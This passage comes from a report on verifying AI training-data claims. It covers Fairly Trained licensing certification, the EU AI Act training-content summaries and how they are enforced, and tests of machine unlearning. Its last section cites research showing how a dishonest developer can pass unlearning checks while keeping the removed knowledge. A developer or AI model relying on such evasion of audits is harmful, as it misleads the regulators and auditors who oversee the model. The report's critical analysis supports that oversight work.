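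The procedure also can't verify all of a model's post-training, because it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist in advance. The verifier needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's secrets. The procedure establishes which documents the developer used, but the accuracy of their licence labels depends on the checks made when the corpus was built, so a novel with a false licence label would pass every test if it were in the declared corpus.

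### Fairly Trained certification

Fairly Trained, a non-profit organisation, certifies generative models whose developers had permission for their training data. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires every text to be provided under contract by someone entitled to license it, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. Models that Fairly Trained sees as relying on fair use don't qualify. A cutoff based on US law, like Talkie's, doesn't guarantee that a text is in the public domain worldwide. For example, a novel published in 1930 by a British writer who died in 1960 is still under copyright in Europe.

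The rules also require any model that a developer builds on, or whose generated text they train on, to meet the same conditions. Many projects have no such requirement, and this one would probably exclude MixtureVitae.

The first nine companies certified by the non-profit Fairly Trained made images, music or singing voices. Fairly Trained certified its first language model, KL3M, in March 2024, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Non-profit Fairly Trained certifies an AI large language model*.

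Certification is based on applicants' written answers to a list of questions, which the certifier's founder describes in Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*. Reviewers look at the data sources, how the developer checked the rights and how it keeps records. They may ask for more information, and they re-evaluate each certificate every year. The published process doesn't mention searching the corpus, testing the model or rerunning training. A large company pays $6,500 for the first year, which wouldn't cover much of that work.

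The organisation therefore trusts that the applicant has listed everything. A certificate is still better evidence than a slogan, because the developer has made specific written statements that a former employee or a lawsuit could later show to be false. Certification does not assess whether the content is hazardous, so a licensed virology archive would qualify.

### The EU's public summary

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content when they release a new model. For models released before then, developers have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the official form.

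The form covers every stage of training, but in little detail. For text, the developer picks one of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The developer also names each public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type, such as text or images. Developers that crawled the web list the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content (smaller companies list fewer), and those that generated training text with models on the market name the models. They don't have to give the proportions in which they mixed the data. Open Future complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission replaced exact figures for size and composition with broad ranges.

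These answers would do little to support a claim of provenance. The Common Pile's 460 billion tokens fall in the same size range as a nine-trillion-token scrape of the web. For text licensed from rights holders, the developer only has to state that it has such agreements and which media they cover, so a developer with a strong claim can give readers very little to check. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) notes that the image company Bria, which reports using only licensed data, had relatively little to disclose for this reason.

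The form is less useful for checking a claim that a developer filtered out hazardous subjects. It has a field for how the developer removed illegal content, but most papers on dangerous pathogens are legal, and no required field covers them.

The list of domains could be more useful, because readers would see the contradiction if a developer advertised a licensed corpus and then listed major newspapers among its crawled sites. But when enforcement began in August 2026, no developer had named the websites it crawled, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) names one public dataset, Common Crawl, without specifying which snapshots. The summary gives categories such as "legal and government resources" where the form asks for domains.

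More developers now comply, at least in form. Researchers found five summaries in January 2026, one of them doubtful, and 39 by early August. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker, has since counted 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but lack it. It gives top marks to two models from Pleias, the company behind Common Corpus, and a C+ and a D+ to GPT-6 Astra. The grades measure how fully and clearly a developer completed the form, so a false but well-written summary could score highly.

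Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to the Commission's notice, however, the office will supervise the summaries without checking whether a developer used particular works, so for now a summary can contradict a developer's claim but can't confirm it.

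### Checking that knowledge has gone

Unlearning is harder to verify than filtering, because the developer did train on the unwanted text and a tester has to determine whether any of the knowledge remains. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, divides the existing tests into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that examine its parameters or how they changed. If either kind finds the knowledge, the unlearning has failed, but both can miss knowledge that remains. Deeb and Roger found that knowledge that seems to have gone can return with retraining.

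*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two procedures that let a dishonest developer pass the main kinds of check while keeping the information it had promised to remove.

Outsiders can check filtering more directly than approximate unlearning, regardless of how well filtering works. A developer who claims to have filtered a corpus is claiming to have left certain documents out, and an auditor can gather direct evidence of that by inspecting the corpus and retraining parts of the run. Retracing an approximate unlearning procedure would only show that the developer had carried it out. In both cases, auditors need separate tests to find out what the model still knows.
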